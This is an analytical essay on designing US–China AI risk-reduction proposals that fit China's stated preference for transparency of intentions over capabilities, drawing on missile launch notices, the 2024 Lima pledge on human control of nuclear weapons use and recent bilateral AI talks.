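# US–China AI risk reduction: designing proposals that fit Chinese views on transparency

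## What China says about transparency, and what a proposal has to satisfy

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and their governments have met several times since 2024 to discuss its dangers. These talks aim to make accidents, misunderstandings and misuse less likely while the two countries continue to compete. Possible steps include an emergency line, a shared pledge, or a warning before something alarming happens. Even when a proposal correctly identifies a risk, Beijing may not respond because of what China would have to reveal to carry it out.

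Washington could plausibly propose that, thirty days before a company in either country releases a powerful new AI model, that company's government send the other government the results of tests on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Neither government wants terrorists to have that help. But the results would also show American officials how good China's best model is, which they could use to judge whether US limits on chip sales to China are working. A Chinese negotiator could therefore turn down the offer despite worrying a great deal about bioterrorism.

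Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear arms control. Transparency of intentions is openness about what a state means to do, including its policies, doctrines and pledges, such as a promise never to fire nuclear weapons first. Transparency of capabilities is openness about what a state can do, including numbers (such as a count of warheads), performance, locations and test results. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misjudgment without limiting forces or technology. Verification is a check by another party that a state is keeping its promise. A frontier model, a term from AI, is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

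In practice, disclosures about intentions and disclosures about capabilities overlap. A government that announces a missile launch in advance is mainly telling its neighbours that it is not attacking them, but it also reveals when and where the launch will happen. Similarly, a government that describes how it tests AI models for dangerous skills reveals something about what its scientists know to look for, even if it never publishes a score.

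### The white paper of November 2025

China's government set out its position on transparency in a policy white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office, issued on 27 November 2025. The doctrine takes up one paragraph in the chapter on nuclear weapons. Under it, nuclear transparency should build trust between states and take account of each country's security environment and interests, and states should practise it "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions". The government's view is that, as international security stands today, openness about intentions and policies is the kind that matters most in practice.

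If transparency is voluntary, no other state can dictate what a country discloses or when. If it follows national conditions, there is no common template, and a country with a small arsenal need not publish what a country with a large one publishes. The reference to the current situation makes the ranking provisional, at least on paper. The drafters do not describe what would have to improve, but they clearly blame "a certain country" that left two missile treaties and is now building the Golden Dome missile shield, which can only be the United States.

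Their main example of transparency is China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. They then list two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence since 1995, and six reports under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say these documents explain the development of China's nuclear capabilities as well as its policy. So they do not refuse in principle to disclose capabilities, though they give no number of warheads.

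A government can change its intentions quickly, while missiles take years to build, so a cautious planner looks at the missiles. But a count of missiles does not show whether their owner plans to strike first. The weaker of two nuclear powers also has more reason to keep its forces secret. Its deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an attack, and they are more likely to survive if the attacker does not know how many there are or where to find them. The same disclosure therefore weakens the smaller force's deterrent more.

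China holds that no measure for reducing nuclear risk suits every nuclear state, because their forces, policies and surroundings differ so much. It "advocates prioritizing crisis prevention" and accuses unnamed others of creating crises while calling for lower risks. This seems to rank prevention above crisis management, meaning the handling of a confrontation once it has begun, although the passage never mentions crisis management. The remedies listed next support that reading. They call on nuclear states to give up deterrence based on first use and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies, which are changes in policy that a hotline would not bring about.

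The doctrine allows for some cooperative measures. The drafters count missile launch notices as confidence-building, and they take some pride in two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms that China led the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling. A glossary is close to ideal under this doctrine because it reduces misunderstanding, every country contributes on the same footing, and none has to reveal anything about its missiles.

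The drafters want the United Nations to play the central role in what they call emerging fields (outer space, cyberspace and AI), and they reject rules for these fields that blocs of countries write among themselves.

### From warheads to AI models

The white paper's section on military AI does not use the word "transparency". The passage on transparency is about nuclear weapons. The claim that Beijing will treat disclosure about AI the way it treats disclosure about warheads is therefore an inference that needs to be supported.

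The AI section itself is part of the argument. In it, the drafters state intentions: humans will keep control of weapons systems and bear the final responsibility, international humanitarian law applies, and China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". They don't disclose which systems the Chinese military has, how well these work or how it tests them. They also write that China will develop military AI according to its own security needs and "the realities of its military development", a phrase close to "national conditions" in the nuclear passage.

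China is also the weaker party in AI hardware, if US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is right that it is "probably many years behind" in chips. He said this in an interview on 20 November 2026, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in thinking so, but four days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. This pressure gives China good reason to hide how much computing power it has and where it gets it, since an honest answer would show the Commerce Department which gap in its restrictions to close next. The white paper's passage on disarmament follows a similar logic. It calls for the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, and for the others to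 join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Applied to AI, this would mean the United States being open about its systems before China is.

Chinese scholars add little on transparency. In late November 2026, Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, welcomed a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands backed a UN role on military AI. He called managing the technology's risks urgent and said dialogue was necessary to keep its use from getting out of control, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of a South China Morning Post report. His remarks are evidence of China's preference for UN forums, but they don't address what anyone should disclose.

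Elsewhere in the same white paper, the Chinese government is much less guarded. It reports its military spending to the UN every year and warns other states of spacecraft re-entries and possible collisions in orbit. It hosts certified monitoring stations for the treaty that would ban nuclear tests, wants a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective verification mechanism, and accepts more chemical weapons inspections than any other country. Some of this discloses capabilities, or comes close, and outsiders do the checking for chemical weapons. So the secrecy may be specific to nuclear forces rather than a general rule of Chinese policy.

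The motive for secrecy also differs between missiles and AI. Hiding a missile helps it survive, but nobody can destroy an AI model by learning its test score, and AI companies in both countries publish scores to win customers. Secrecy about AI would more likely protect China's position in the contest over chips, along with the details of military and intelligence uses. Protecting its position on chips could matter less if that contest cooled.

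The inference is therefore usable only as a default assumption. It would no longer hold if China agreed even once to swap test results with Washington, and an official forum now exists where that could happen.

### The official talks so far

The US and China have held few official meetings on AI. In November 2024, between the first and second meetings, their leaders made one statement, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

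- Geneva, May 2024. Envoys of the two governments held the first US–China talks on AI, which grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco the previous November. The session was closed, and each government issued its own summary, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The White House described an exchange on approaches to AI safety and said that it had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), without giving details. The Chinese Foreign Ministry protested against American "restrictions and pressure" in the field. Both acknowledged that AI poses risks.
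- Beijing, May 2026. Donald Trump and Xi met for the first of their summits that year. What it yielded on AI is unclear. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), credits the next summit with the agreement to alert each other to serious AI incidents.
- Washington, September 2026. At a round of trade talks in the United States the two sides held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (It was the first under the trade consultation mechanism; Geneva had come before it.) During Xi's state visit that month the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as the state news agency announced in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
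- Shenzhen, November 2026. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese version is vaguer. In Xinhua's account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of preventing security risks and of keeping AI under human control. The Foreign Ministry's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems, a gap that a Czech journalist noticed in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It does promise more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

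A dialogue round was planned for November. Gilad Abiri's opinion essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the talks should take up next, appeared in Caixin on 24 November with a note that the session would take place that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), gave the date as the 27th. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

In the latest news, from early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and prevention, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. They are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but progress is slow, reportedly because of disagreement inside the American administration. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting was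 days away. Whatever the white paper's drafters meant by putting crisis prevention first, these contacts show that Beijing is willing to discuss crisis communications, and that reluctance about a given measure sometimes comes from the American side.

Every AI measure the two governments have announced since 2024 is a meeting, a channel or a statement of intent. None obliges either side to disclose what its systems can do. This fits the doctrine but only weakly confirms it, because wary rivals usually start with talk, and the American side has not been asking for much more. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, but he did not mention exchanging the results.

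### Questions to put to a proposal

To the extent that the doctrine applies to AI, it suggests four questions to ask about any measure. The hypothetical exchange of test results is a convenient example to apply them to.

A measure can require governments to disclose their intentions, their capabilities, or both. An exchange of test results discloses capabilities. If each government instead told the other which dangers it requires its companies to test for, it would be describing policy, which China already publishes. Many proposals mix the two and can be split in this way to see how much of the safety benefit the policy half keeps. Sometimes it keeps most of it. With test results it probably keeps rather little, since the point of the exchange was to learn that a particular model is dangerous.

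The forum in which a proposal is negotiated affects how China is likely to receive it. Beijing says that AI rules belong at the UN, yet it has agreed to a dialogue with the United States and put it under the trade talks, so its doctrine does not rule out a bilateral measure. A text that Washington settles with its allies before asking China to sign would face more resistance, whatever its content, because the white paper rejects rules made by blocs. The forum also affects what China may ask for in return. In trade talks, Chinese officials can easily answer a request about AI safety with a request about chips, and their protest in Geneva suggests that they would.

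It also matters whether a proposal targets private actors or the other state. A measure against terrorists or criminals puts both governments on the same side, but a measure against misuse by governments makes one of them the suspect, as Washington did in Geneva with its remark about the PRC. Bessent came close to doing the same in November 2026, when he described American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks. The exchange of test results avoids this problem, since its purpose is to keep weapons out of private hands. It would still fail because of what it discloses, since a proposal has to be acceptable in both its target and its disclosures.

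Finally, both sides must be able to do the same thing without exposing the capability gap, meaning the distance between their best systems or between the computing power behind them. This requires procedural reciprocity, where both sides follow the same steps whatever the size or quality of what each has. For example, both can confirm that a developer ran a required safety test, or promise to answer an emergency line within the hour, regardless of who is ahead. Identical obligations alone are not enough. If both countries had to report every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the reports would still show who has more of the large models.

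These questions only concern whether China might accept a measure. A measure could satisfy all of them without revealing anything that anyone needed to know, so each case also needs a question about what each side still does not know once the measure is in place.

The Shenzhen understanding shows why. It suits Chinese preferences very well because it is a pledge about intentions, it applies equally to both armed forces, and either country could keep it whichever of them has the better AI. But neither government has publicly explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear, as the article on Centrum.cz points out, whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or a person would have to confirm each strike. Washington does not know which of these Beijing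 has in mind, or whether Chinese units follow either. The American administration has not defined sufficient human involvement either, so Beijing has the same doubts about American units.

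## Missile launch notices: refused from Washington, agreed with Moscow

China has exchanged notices of missile launches with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009, but it gave no real answer when the United States proposed launch notices in November 2023. Such notices reveal little about the missile, so Beijing must be judging these proposals by more than how much they disclose.

### The American offer

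According to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), a delegation led by the US State Department proposed missile launch notices, a crisis hotline, and space deconfliction at an arms control meeting with Chinese officials. Space deconfliction means steps to keep the two countries' activities in orbit from colliding or looking hostile.

Six months later Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in written testimony, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2024), that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had not given "a substantive response". She promised to "increase diplomatic pressure". She testified on 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva talks on AI, so Beijing was not refusing to talk about risk in general.

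Washington had also left unanswered a Chinese proposal on no first use of nuclear weapons. Liang and Kuramitsu report that when a senator asked Jenkins about the proposal, she said she knew of it but that other parts of the government would have to consider it.

### What a launch notice contains

Under their agreement, China and Russia must each tell the other before launching a ballistic missile with a range above 2,000 kilometres roughly in the other's direction, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. For China, that means launches towards the west, north-west, north and north-east. The agreement also covers satellite launches in any direction.

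The notice must arrive between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch. It gives the category of rocket, the launch area, the date and the time. For a missile it adds the expected impact area or areas, and for a space rocket the compass direction of flight. A second message follows within 48 hours of the launch. Both sides keep the notices confidential and meet every year to discuss how the system is working. Each side may launch one missile without notice during the first five years, and two a year after that.

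These details help because officers watching for an attack have only minutes to interpret what they see. If a missile launches from the expected place at the expected time, they can treat it as a test. They can also work out roughly how far it is meant to fly, and several impact areas may suggest that it carries several warheads. They do not learn how accurate the missile is, how many China has or where China keeps them.

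China also publishes some of this information already. Before missile tests, it regularly warns pilots and ships of a danger zone and the hours to avoid it, though the warnings need not name the hazard.

The larger risk for China is how the recipient uses the notice. Alberque and colleagues suggest China may fear that notices would tell American intelligence when to watch. A country with better sensors can learn more from the same notice, so notifying Washington could harm China more than notifying Moscow. Routine notices would also reveal something about China's capabilities by showing how often it tests. In 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined, by the US Defense Department's count.

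Even so, China notified the United States once. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental ballistic missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. China said it had told "relevant countries" beforehand, reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. It gave this notice when relations with Washington were poor and it had already suspended their nuclear arms control talks. The State Council Information Office later cited the notice in its white paper, alongside the agreement with Russia.

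### Why Moscow got a different answer

Chinese and Russian officials credit the agreement to the friendship between their countries. In 2021 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman presented its ten-year extension as proof that the partnership was "at a high level", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the Russian foreign ministry spoke of the "trusting nature" of relations. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification* records that the two countries signed the original agreement during a visit by Vladimir Putin, as part of a large package of economic and political deals.

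The history of China's agreement with Russia is less cordial than the official statements suggest. Most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russia, and Moscow disliked not knowing about them. In 2008 Putin told President George W. Bush that Russia's foreign minister was working hard on an agreement. Alberque and colleagues think China still had some mistrust of Russia when it eventually signed. Countries can agree to notices without being friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile launches in 1988 and India and Pakistan did in 2005. China itself agreed with India in 1996 to give notice of large exercises and of military flights near their disputed border.

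A narrower version of the political explanation is more convincing. In 1994 China and Russia pledged not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and by 2009, when they agreed to exchange launch notices, they had settled most of their border disputes. China values a no-first-use pledge above any other declaration of intent, and Washington has never given it one. This sequence fits the white paper's ranking of intentions above capabilities, although a single case cannot show that the pledge was a precondition.

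A general objection to binding duties does not seem to explain why China has avoided one on launches with Washington, because its agreement with Russia is binding. In December 2020 the Chinese and Russian defence ministers extended that agreement for ten years with the approval of both heads of state, according to China's State Council (2020). The right to skip a few launches may have made the duty easier for China to accept. With Washington, the Pacific notice of 2024 was voluntary, and a 2014 memorandum between the two militaries on notifying each other of major activities obliges neither to do so.

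The contents and timing of the American package explain less of China's refusal. China already had a presidential hotline with the United States from 1998, a defence telephone link from 2008 and a space hotline from 2015, so two of the three offers resembled arrangements it had accepted before. (Chinese officials have often failed to answer these lines, so a new one might not have changed much.) As for timing, China had cut off defence contacts in August 2022, but a week after the November 2023 meeting Xi Jinping told Joe Biden that he was willing to talk about arms control, and several military channels reopened in 2024. The three proposals still made no progress before Biden left office.

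If China refused because of the package, the package may have been too small. Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues have argued that launch notices should be part of a wider arms control framework that addresses the imbalance between the US and Chinese arsenals.

Another suspicion is that safety measures make the United States bolder, because American commanders who know that a hotline will contain any accident will sail closer to the Chinese coast. The white paper's complaint about states that create crises suggests the same concern. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a disagreement about sequence, in which American officials expect guardrails to improve relations while Chinese officials want better relations first.

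I find this explanation persuasive for hotlines and rules on encounters at sea. It fits launch notices poorly, since knowing the date of a Chinese missile test does not make it safer to send a destroyer through the Taiwan Strait. It could explain Beijing's silence on launch notices only if Beijing was rejecting the American agenda as a whole.

American pressure may have made that more likely. Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, argued that Chinese leaders cannot be seen to start arms control talks under pressure from Washington. If so, Jenkins's promise of more pressure would have made a reply harder, but it cannot have caused the six months of silence before it.

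The simplest explanation for why China agreed to launch notices with Moscow but not with Washington is the direction of the missiles. China's long-range tests normally fly towards Russia and seldom towards the United States, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. This explanation also fits China's decision to give notice when it fired over the Pacific in 2024, and the lack of a launch agreement between China and India, which do not usually test towards each other.

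The cases also fit another rule, that China makes binding commitments to partners and offers rivals an occasional courtesy. Three or four cases are too few to show which rule is right, or whether both are. The direction of missile flight also doesn't explain why China ignored the offers on a hotline and on space. Direction should matter less in future, because China has tested a weapon that flies part of an orbit and can reach its target from either side of the globe. If Beijing keeps refusing launch notices as such weapons spread, it will seem more likely that direction was an excuse.

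### Would a safer arsenal change the answer?

Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers a broader explanation that allows for change. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), an article in the journal International Security, he argues that China, as the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship, developed its own tradition of arms control. This tradition values secrecy and puts building military capability ahead of reassuring others.

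Wu's shorter account, *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), traces this to China's experience. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. The established powers proposed limits on nuclear testing after doing plenty of it themselves. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Chinese officials came to see arms control as a way of holding China back.

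Wu thinks these beliefs need to change as the arsenal grows. Outside estimates put it at about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and China is building some 320 new missile silos. The logic is that if a country is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it has less to lose from openness and can pay more attention to accidents.

Wu writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He does not say that more warheads alone will bring this about, and he writes that American missile defences and weapons designed to destroy nuclear forces still worry them. He wants Washington to show restraint and accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. Some of this is advice to both governments rather than a forecast. Rust (2025), in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a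 New Era of Arms Control?*, is more hopeful and sees the new weapons as a sign that an opportunity for arms control may be emerging, though he too doubts that a breakthrough is near.

The agreement with Russia is a difficulty for Wu's argument. China signed it in 2009, with a much smaller arsenal than it has now, so a secure arsenal was not a condition for that set of notices. He could reply that Chinese planners feared American forces rather than Russian ones. The Cold War hotline is a second difficulty. Moscow agreed to it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis and well before the Soviet Union had closed the gap with Washington in strategic forces. That timing suggests that a frightening crisis may do more for risk reduction than a secure arsenal does.

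Wu's view is also hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a Chinese refusal by saying that the arsenal is not yet secure enough. The clearest evidence against him would be if China still refused launch notices after it had filled its silos, the United States had limited its missile defences, and Chinese strategists had expressed confidence. It would also count against him if China signed while the Golden Dome missile shield was going ahead and those strategists were still worried, since security would then not have been the condition. The 2024 notice supports him only weakly. It came during the build-up, but it was a single notice for an unusual test.

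### What an AI notice could borrow

China's silence after November 2023 shows that a proposal can fail even if it discloses very little. However carefully American officials word a proposal for notices about AI systems, they should expect to need something else as well, such as a declaration that Beijing wants or a danger that already worries both governments.

The form of the Russian agreement would carry over fairly well to AI. It requires notice only in narrow circumstances, sets a short, fixed list of what each notice contains, keeps notices confidential and lets each side leave out a few cases. One government could, for example, tell the other a day in advance that it will hold a naval exercise with autonomous drones, giving the area and hours but not how well the drones work. Both sides could do this regardless of which has the better drones.

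The trigger for giving notice would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. A range of 2,000 kilometres is a simple physical threshold, and a missile's range is rarely much of a secret. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the computing power used to train it, which China has good reason to hide.

A missing notice would also be much harder to detect for AI training than for missile launches. Radars and satellites can detect a launch, so Russia has a fair chance of knowing when China has failed to report one. Nobody can observe model training in the same way, so a government that received no notice could not tell whether no training had happened or the other side had chosen not to report it.

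A launch notice keeps a test from being mistaken for an attack. Announcing a new chatbot in advance would not serve that purpose, because its release does not look like an attack. The closer parallels are AI systems that act near the other side's forces or inside its computer networks, where a malfunction could be mistaken for a hostile order. Accidents inside networks call for a message after the event, which is the purpose of the incident channel agreed in September 2026. For systems acting near the other side's forces, drones and uncrewed ships are the obvious place to start, since the two armed forces are already discussing unsafe encounters.

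## A declaration of intent: human control over nuclear weapons use

A year after China left the American offer of launch notices unanswered, it accepted a statement about nuclear risk. On 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to disclose anything about its arsenal, and neither can check whether the other keeps its word. Few measures fit the doctrine in China's white paper better, so the Lima statement is a good test of how useful a pure statement of intent is.

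### What the two governments published

The two governments published separate summaries of the meeting, or readouts, instead of a joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible" way.

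The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), describes the presidents as "stressing" the need for human control over nuclear weapons use instead of affirming it. The rest of the nuclear sentence is the same in English, but the sentence on military AI is missing. It appeared about three and a half hours later in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), where a spokesperson gave both points. The two governments therefore agree on what their leaders endorsed in Lima, but not on what they endorsed at the 2026 Shenzhen summit.

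The nuclear sentence never mentions AI, and only its place in a paragraph on AI connects it to the subject. Affirming a need is also weaker than making a promise, although Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an agreement when he briefed reporters that day. He also said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

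### How Beijing came to accept it

The idea came from the West. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

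China did not take this up at once. In September 2024 it did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul that included a passage on nuclear weapons. The document covered military AI in general, so China may not have objected to the nuclear passage. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed since September, Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing and would only say that the two sides had no such agreement at their November 2023 summit and had one now.

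*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 with laying the groundwork for the Biden–Xi agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. But VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that those talks were not believed to have touched on the issue.

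In the other account, credit goes to an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University that had met eleven times since 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, said at a public event that its members had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents then endorsed the principle (Brookings transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). Kahl has an interest in claiming credit, and the dialogue's agreement coming first does not prove that it influenced the presidents. Still, the dialogue could have shown officials in advance that the other side's experts accepted the principle.

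### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which is one step in a longer process. Sensors first detect something, analysts or software interpret it, and staff present options to a leader. Once the leader decides, the order travels to the crews who launch the weapon.

Suppose early-warning software analyzing radar and satellite data reports, with high confidence, that forty missiles are on their way. The president has a few minutes to decide and orders retaliation. A human made the decision, so the government kept its pledge of human control, even if the software was wrong and the president had no other information.

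Decision-support software raises a similar problem. It might offer a leader three responses and leave out waiting for better information, so the leader would choose freely from an incomplete set of options.

Delegated authority raises the question of which human is in control. A leader could authorise a bunker crew in advance to launch if it loses contact with the capital. A government could also program a machine to retaliate under set conditions, then argue that a human made the decision by approving the program. Most people would call that a breach, but the declaration's wording leaves this unclear.

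The Western promise of 2022 was wider than the Lima statement, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, including the warning before it and the launch after it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Biden administration used nearly the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. So in Lima, Biden affirmed less than his government had already promised on its own, and anything new came from the Chinese side.

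China has published little that would fill the gaps. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper describes a highly centralised command in which units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the top military body. It also lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. Automation is tempting for both functions, but the paper does not mention what part software plays in them.

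The two sides may also mean different things by human control. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, worked on the glossary of AI terms that the Brookings dialogue published in August 2024. She said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it was also mapping how each country's technology and security culture shaped its understanding of AI.

The narrow wording may have made the agreement possible. A promise about everything that informs a nuclear decision would prompt questions about which warning systems already use AI, and answering them would disclose capabilities.

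### Older pledges of the same kind

China had made similar declarations before, though it did not always welcome them. In 1997 the United States proposed that the two countries stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. China also insisted on a mutual no-first-use pledge, and the attempt failed, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998).

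China dropped the condition the next year. On 27 June 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that they would not target the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at each other. Jiang also restated China's no-first-use policy, and Clinton said the American position on first use had not changed. When a reporter asked about the connection, Jiang repeated the targeting pledge and the no-first-use policy as separate points, saying "full stop" after each. *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records the exchange.

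Clinton claimed that the pledge would eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch. Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that critics called it unverifiable and largely symbolic, since crews can retarget a missile in minutes.

In January 2022 the leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". PTI's *Five nuclear-weapon states issue first joint statement on preventing N-war, arms race* (2022) reports that they also reaffirmed that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state. China takes credit for promoting the statement. PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) notes that Russia says it initiated the statement. Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear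 forces on heightened alert.

China values a no-first-use declaration above any other. It sent the other four powers a draft treaty on no first use in 1994, and in July 2024, four months before Lima, it asked again for a treaty or at least a political statement. In Lima it settled for an American idea that did not advance no first use, much as it had in 1998.

The white paper lists the 1998 pledge among China's efforts to promote mutual no-first-use, although China had resisted making that pledge. It omits the Lima statement. China may have thought the statement belonged to an American president who had left office, or it may simply not value the statement much.

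### How a pledge nobody can check might work

The U.S. State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025) put "significant value" on joint statements about human control, because they can give assurances about how states adopt new technology. Yet according to Erlanger, American doctrine had always rejected no-first-use pledges as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable". A promise to keep launch decisions under human control is no easier to verify than a no-first-use pledge.

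Washington's refusal to sign a no-first-use pledge is some evidence that such pledges matter, since it would lose nothing by signing a meaningless one. A senior official told Erlanger that there were alliance reasons in Asia not to change the doctrine, because Japan and others rely on American nuclear protection. This implies that the allies might believe the pledge.

One way a pledge could affect behaviour is by setting a public standard against which others can question a government's conduct. In April 2024, Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, asked China to explain how its nuclear build-up was consistent with its no-first-use pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Since Xi and Biden met in Lima, diplomats from either country can quote the other's leader if they hear that it plans to automate nuclear retaliation.

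Officials can also cite the text in internal debates. If a general wants software that launches without waiting for an order, an opponent inside the ministry can point out that the head of state has ruled out such systems. This might count for more in Beijing, where Xi is still in office and his words carry great weight with officials, than in Washington, where the president has changed. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep the agreement. No public record shows an official in either country using the text this way, but such an argument would normally be secret.

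Defectors, intercepted messages or accidents could also expose a government that had secretly automated its launches. It would look reckless and, after Lima, dishonest, which would make it harder to win support for its next agreement. How much this deters a government depends on the chance of discovery, which is small for software deep inside a command system.

Finally, a pledge can lead to further work. Sullivan argued that the two countries had to start with basic principles and build from there. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, likewise called the five-power declaration a foundation and told leaders to put their governments to work on it. But according to aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk between Geneva and the summit of May 2026, so the Lima pledge led to no official discussion of its terms for eighteen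 months. The change of administration explains part of the delay.

### The case that it is cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A state planning to break its promise would send the same message as one planning to keep it. If China would have agreed to the Lima statement whether or not it planned to automate its nuclear launches, the statement gave American analysts no reason to change their estimates of that risk.

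The state most tempted to automate its nuclear response would also be especially keen to sign the declaration. The strongest motive for an automatic response is fear that a surprise attack will kill the leaders before they can give an order. A country with that fear would want to sign because refusing would draw attention to its plans.

A pledge that nobody can verify or enforce can still be believable when the side making it has no reason to lie. Leaders generally want to keep the power to launch for themselves, and Xi, who has concentrated so much authority in himself, seems unlikely to give it to a machine. But this also means that the pledge changes little, because he would have kept control without it. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

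A declaration could still help if neither country wants to automate but each would do so if it thought the other was about to. Then neither gains by lying, and an exchange of assurances can keep both from acting out of fear. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, described a similar problem in which each side has an incentive to cut corners on safety if it thinks the other does not understand how AI fails. The two teams therefore wrote memos early on explaining how they understood AI's failure modes, and he thinks this helped counter the argument for rushing.

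The memos were better evidence than the Lima sentence because anyone can promise human control, but explaining how a warning system might mistake a satellite launch for an attack takes some knowledge. A country can also explain this without revealing anything about its own radars. If the Chinese government were willing to exchange such papers officially, it would tell Washington more than it did in Lima while keeping to its preference for disclosing intentions and policies.

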